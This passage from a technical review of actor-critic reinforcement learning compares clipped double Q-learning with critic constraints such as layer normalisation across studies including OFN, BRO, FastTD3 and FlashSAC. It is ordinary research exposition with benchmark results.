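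*Layer normalisation* has a similar effect. It subtracts the mean of a layer's signals and divides by their standard deviation, so a layer of 256 units has a signal vector of length √256 = 16. If only an activation function that sets negative signals to zero comes between this vector and the final weights w, the estimate cannot exceed 16‖w‖. Implementations usually add a learned scale, which loosens the bound. The bound stops an unseen action from receiving an arbitrarily high estimate, but the weights can still grow during training, and a spurious peak can still form below the bound.

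With OFN, the Q-values did not diverge even after 100,000 priming updates, and the agent began learning immediately. On a standard set of 15 tasks, with ten runs each, OFN clearly improved on plain SAC at both 8 and 32 updates per step. With 8 updates, its mean score was comparable to that of an agent that used 32 updates and periodically reset all its weights. On simulated dogs, which have dozens of joints, plain SAC with resets did no better than a random policy, while OFN learned well even with one update per step. High-dimensional tasks can evidently cause divergence even without a high update ratio.

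Hussing and colleagues also used OFN to test the effect of taking the minimum of two critics. On hopper-hop, where a one-legged robot must hop, a single critic with OFN outperformed both OFN with two critics and SAC with resets. They suspected that pessimistic value estimates hurt performance on this task. But a single critic was better in only a few environments, and in some others it made learning unstable. They conclude that overestimation, which the minimum counters, and divergence, which OFN counters, are probably separate problems, and that both need treatment.

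### Sixty-four versions of SAC

The broadest comparison of clipping with other remedies comes from Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*. They took SAC and combined options from three groups, using at most one from each:

| Group | Options, besides none |
|---|---|
| Pessimism in the critic | clipped double Q-learning, TOP, GPL |
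| Constraints on the critic network | layer normalisation, spectral normalisation, weight decay |
| Keeping the networks able to learn | periodic resets, concatenated ReLU, sharpness-aware minimisation |

TOP and GPL, described earlier, adjust the level of pessimism during training. Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can amplify its input, and weight decay steadily shrinks the weights. Resets return all weights to random values but keep the replay buffer. Concatenated ReLU is an activation function that keeps the positive and negative parts of each signal. Sharpness-aware minimisation is an optimiser that favours solutions where small weight changes have little effect.

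Four choices in each of three groups give 64 designs. Nauman and colleagues trained every design on 14 tasks, at 2 and at 16 updates per time step, with ten random seeds, for a total of 17,920 runs. Seven tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite and mostly involved walking, running and hopping. The other seven came from MetaWorld, in which a robot arm pushes, hammers or picks up objects.

They measured overestimation against a Monte Carlo estimate from five sampled rollouts. With so few rollouts, the measure is better for comparing groups of many runs than for judging a single agent.

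Layer normalisation, spectral normalisation and resets all reduced overestimation more than the pessimism methods did, although only the pessimism methods were designed to reduce it. Network constraints and resets also generally improved scores more than pessimism did, and adding pessimism to either tended to lower the return. GPL was the least robust option overall. On the Control Suite at 16 updates per step, the best combination was layer normalisation with resets, which worked well with every pessimism method.

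Across tasks, overestimation correlated more strongly with return than any other quantity tracked, and the correlation was negative. This correlation does not show that overestimation causes low returns in every case. On the simulated dogs, the size of the critic's gradients predicted return better, and very large gradients coincided with low returns almost everywhere. Exploding critic gradients can produce both inflated values and a bad policy. On MetaWorld, successful runs formed two clusters, one with overestimation and one with underestimation of about the same size.

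#### Exceptions

Several results do not fit a simple ranking of layer normalisation above clipping:

- TOP did well on the Control Suite, so adjusting pessimism by return can still help there.
- Layer normalisation performed very poorly on MetaWorld, where spectral normalisation was the better choice.
- On the dogs, the choice of pessimism method hardly mattered once layer normalisation and resets were in place.
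- In a small test with camera images, using three seeds, layer normalisation cut the score on acrobot-swingup from 173 to 88. It raised the score on hopper-hop from 75 to 116, but the reported spreads were around 30.

The effect of clipping also depended on the type of task. In their conclusion, Nauman and colleagues describe it as effective for locomotion on the Control Suite but clearly harmful for manipulation on MetaWorld. This seems to conflict with their finding that dropping pessimism helped on both benchmarks. Most likely, clipping helps a locomotion agent only when it has no other regularisation with the same effect.

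Hopper-hop is an exception even among locomotion tasks. An appendix shows that clipping hurt performance there and that neither resets nor layer normalisation fixed the problem. This agrees with Hussing and colleagues, who found a single critic better on the same task. Clipping also hurt performance on quadruped-run, but there the other methods compensated for it. If pessimism steers the policy towards poor but predictable behaviour, stabilising the network will not necessarily change that behaviour. In TD3's own ablations, clipping considerably raised the return of a hopping robot from a different benchmark with a different reward, so the robot's body is not what makes pessimism harmful.

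All 64 designs start from SAC, which uses the minimum of its critics' estimates to train the actor as well as to compute targets. Pessimism may therefore restrict SAC's choice of actions more than TD3's, so the results apply to TD3 only by analogy.

### What replaces the minimum

Nauman and colleagues do not say what their agents use when clipping is off, but *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) states that they averaged the Q-values. That also fits the description of TOP in the comparison, since its lower pessimism level of 0 amounts to averaging.

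Averaging two critics still reduces overestimation compared with using one, as DDPG does. If the critics' errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of σ/√2. In the earlier example of ten equally good actions with standard normal errors, an actor that picks the best action under one critic overestimates its value by 1.54, and an actor that uses the average overestimates it by 1.54/√2, or 1.09. Averaging removes 29% of the maximisation bias when errors are independent, and less when they are shared. If an agent that averages its critics shows little overestimation, most of the improvement must come from the critics having smaller errors to begin with.

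BRO, a large-network agent, appears to show this. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024) builds it on SAC with a critic of about 5 million parameters, roughly seven times the usual size, and layer normalisation after each fully connected layer. It also uses weight decay, periodic resets and ten updates per time step. The training targets and the main actor use the average of two critics. A second actor, used only to gather data, is trained with a bonus where the critics disagree.

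When they put clipping back into BRO, the score fell about as seriously as when they shrank the critic to a standard size or cut the updates to one per step. These were the three most damaging changes they tried, averaged over ten tasks with ten seeds each. They also kept the rest of BRO fixed and swapped its critic network for two others on the dog tasks:

| Critic network | Final return | Average Q-value | TD error |
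|---|---|---|---|
| With layer normalisation | 763.5 | 58 | 0.38 |
| With spectral normalisation | 73.5 | 154 | 43,100 |
| Plain | 167 | 120,000 | 60,300,000 |

Rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1, so at γ = 0.99 the discounted reward cannot exceed 100. An average of 120,000 therefore cannot be a true value, even with SAC's entropy bonuses. All three networks used averaged targets, and only the layer-normalised one stayed in a plausible range. Plain SAC, which takes the minimum, also fails on the dog tasks in the experiments of Hussing and colleagues. On these tasks, neither the minimum nor the average is enough to make an unconstrained critic work, but adding layer normalisation to a critic that averages can.

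The value of 58 does not rule out some overestimation, because it is an average over training and the researchers give no matching average of true values. BRO's experiments also restored clipping only to a network that was already well regularised, so they measure how much clipping reduces performance there but not how much it might help in other networks.

### Current practice

The two papers on FastTD3 come closest to testing whether layer normalisation explains the disagreement. The first version, from May 2025, trains TD3 on data from hundreds or thousands of simulated robots running in parallel. It uses batches of 32,768 transitions, a critic that predicts a distribution of returns, and no layer normalisation. With this setup, Seo and colleagues found that using the minimum of the two critics' estimates generally did better than using their average across a range of tasks, though they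 still recommend tuning the choice for each task. Layer normalisation slowed training without a significant gain, which they attribute to the unusually varied data.

The same lead researchers reached the opposite result in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, December 2025), where they trained FastTD3 and a SAC counterpart, FastSAC, to control all the joints of humanoid robots. Layer normalisation now stabilised performance, and averaging the critics beat taking the minimum for both algorithms. The published comparison is for FastSAC on one walking task with rough terrain.

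The reversal fits the idea that a normalised critic no longer needs the minimum. But the second study also used different tasks, much weaker weight decay and new exploration settings, so layer normalisation was not the only difference. Training TD3 with the minimum and with the average, each with a normalised and a plain critic, would separate the effects.

| Agent | Constraint on the critic network | Value in the training target |
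|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC (2021) | none; a penalty keeps the actor near the data | minimum |
| SAC with OFN (2024) | features scaled to length 1 | minimum; a single critic was better on a few tasks |
| BRO (2024) | layer normalisation, weight decay, resets | average |
| FastTD3 (May 2025) | weight decay, no layer normalisation | minimum in general, tuned by task |
| FastTD3 and FastSAC (December 2025) | layer normalisation, weaker weight decay | average |

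Newer agents with large networks put more emphasis on constraining the critic. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) introduces SimbaV2, which scales the weights and features of SAC's networks to length 1 and rescales the rewards. SimbaV2's gradients and weights stayed stable where its predecessor's fluctuated, and it outperformed BRO on average over 57 tasks while using one update per step. The predecessor already had layer normalisation, so that measure alone may not be enough on large networks.

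Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSAC*, also bound weights, features and gradients. They say they start from SAC with the minimum of two critics, but they attribute stable training to the bounds. They also make only two updates for every 1,024 new transitions, because each update gives the critic another chance to learn from its own errors. In more than 60 tasks across ten simulators, FlashSAC outperformed other strong agents that learn from stored data. Because it combines many changes, this result does not show how much each one contributed.

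TD3 is still used in its original form for smaller problems. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) uses it to train a simulated underwater vehicle to follow a pipeline, taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates and keeping the original noise clip and policy update delay.

### A symptom or a separate problem

One reading of these results is that unconstrained critics give extreme estimates for unseen actions, which then feed back through the targets. Taking the minimum of the two critics lowers the targets but doesn't fix the source of the error. If so, once the network is constrained, clipping only adds pessimism.

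The earlier formula for the minimum shows how a network constraint could turn clipping from helpful to harmful. Suppose both critics share a bias of 2 at the target action, and their other errors have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Taking the minimum lowers the estimate by 0.40 on average, leaving an overestimate of 1.60. If the constraint reduces the shared bias to 0.2 and changes nothing else, taking the minimum leaves an underestimate of 0.20. At γ = 0.99, a constant underestimate of 0.20 accumulates to about 20. If the constraint also made the critics agree more closely, the minimum would lower the estimate by less, and clipping would do less harm. None of these studies reports how much the critics disagree with and without layer normalisation.

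The other reading is that taking the minimum of two critics is still necessary wherever nothing else limits them. The first version of FastTD3 supports this reading, because the minimum helped even with abundant fresh data. Hussing and colleagues' finding that a single normalised critic became unstable on some tasks supports it too, although their comparison also removed the benefit of averaging two critics.

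The evidence favours the first reading for runaway values. Taking the minimum of two critics, as SAC does, did not prevent divergence during priming, at high update ratios or on the dog tasks, but normalisation largely did. The second reading has more support for the milder bias that comes from selecting overrated actions, though mainly in agents without layer normalisation. Neither reading holds for every type of task. On MetaWorld, layer normalisation did poorly and clipping still hurt, so the absence of normalisation does not by itself make clipping useful.

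None of these experiments included the direct test of exploitation described earlier, so a normalised critic may have lower estimates everywhere while its actor still chooses actions at a small, spurious peak in those estimates.
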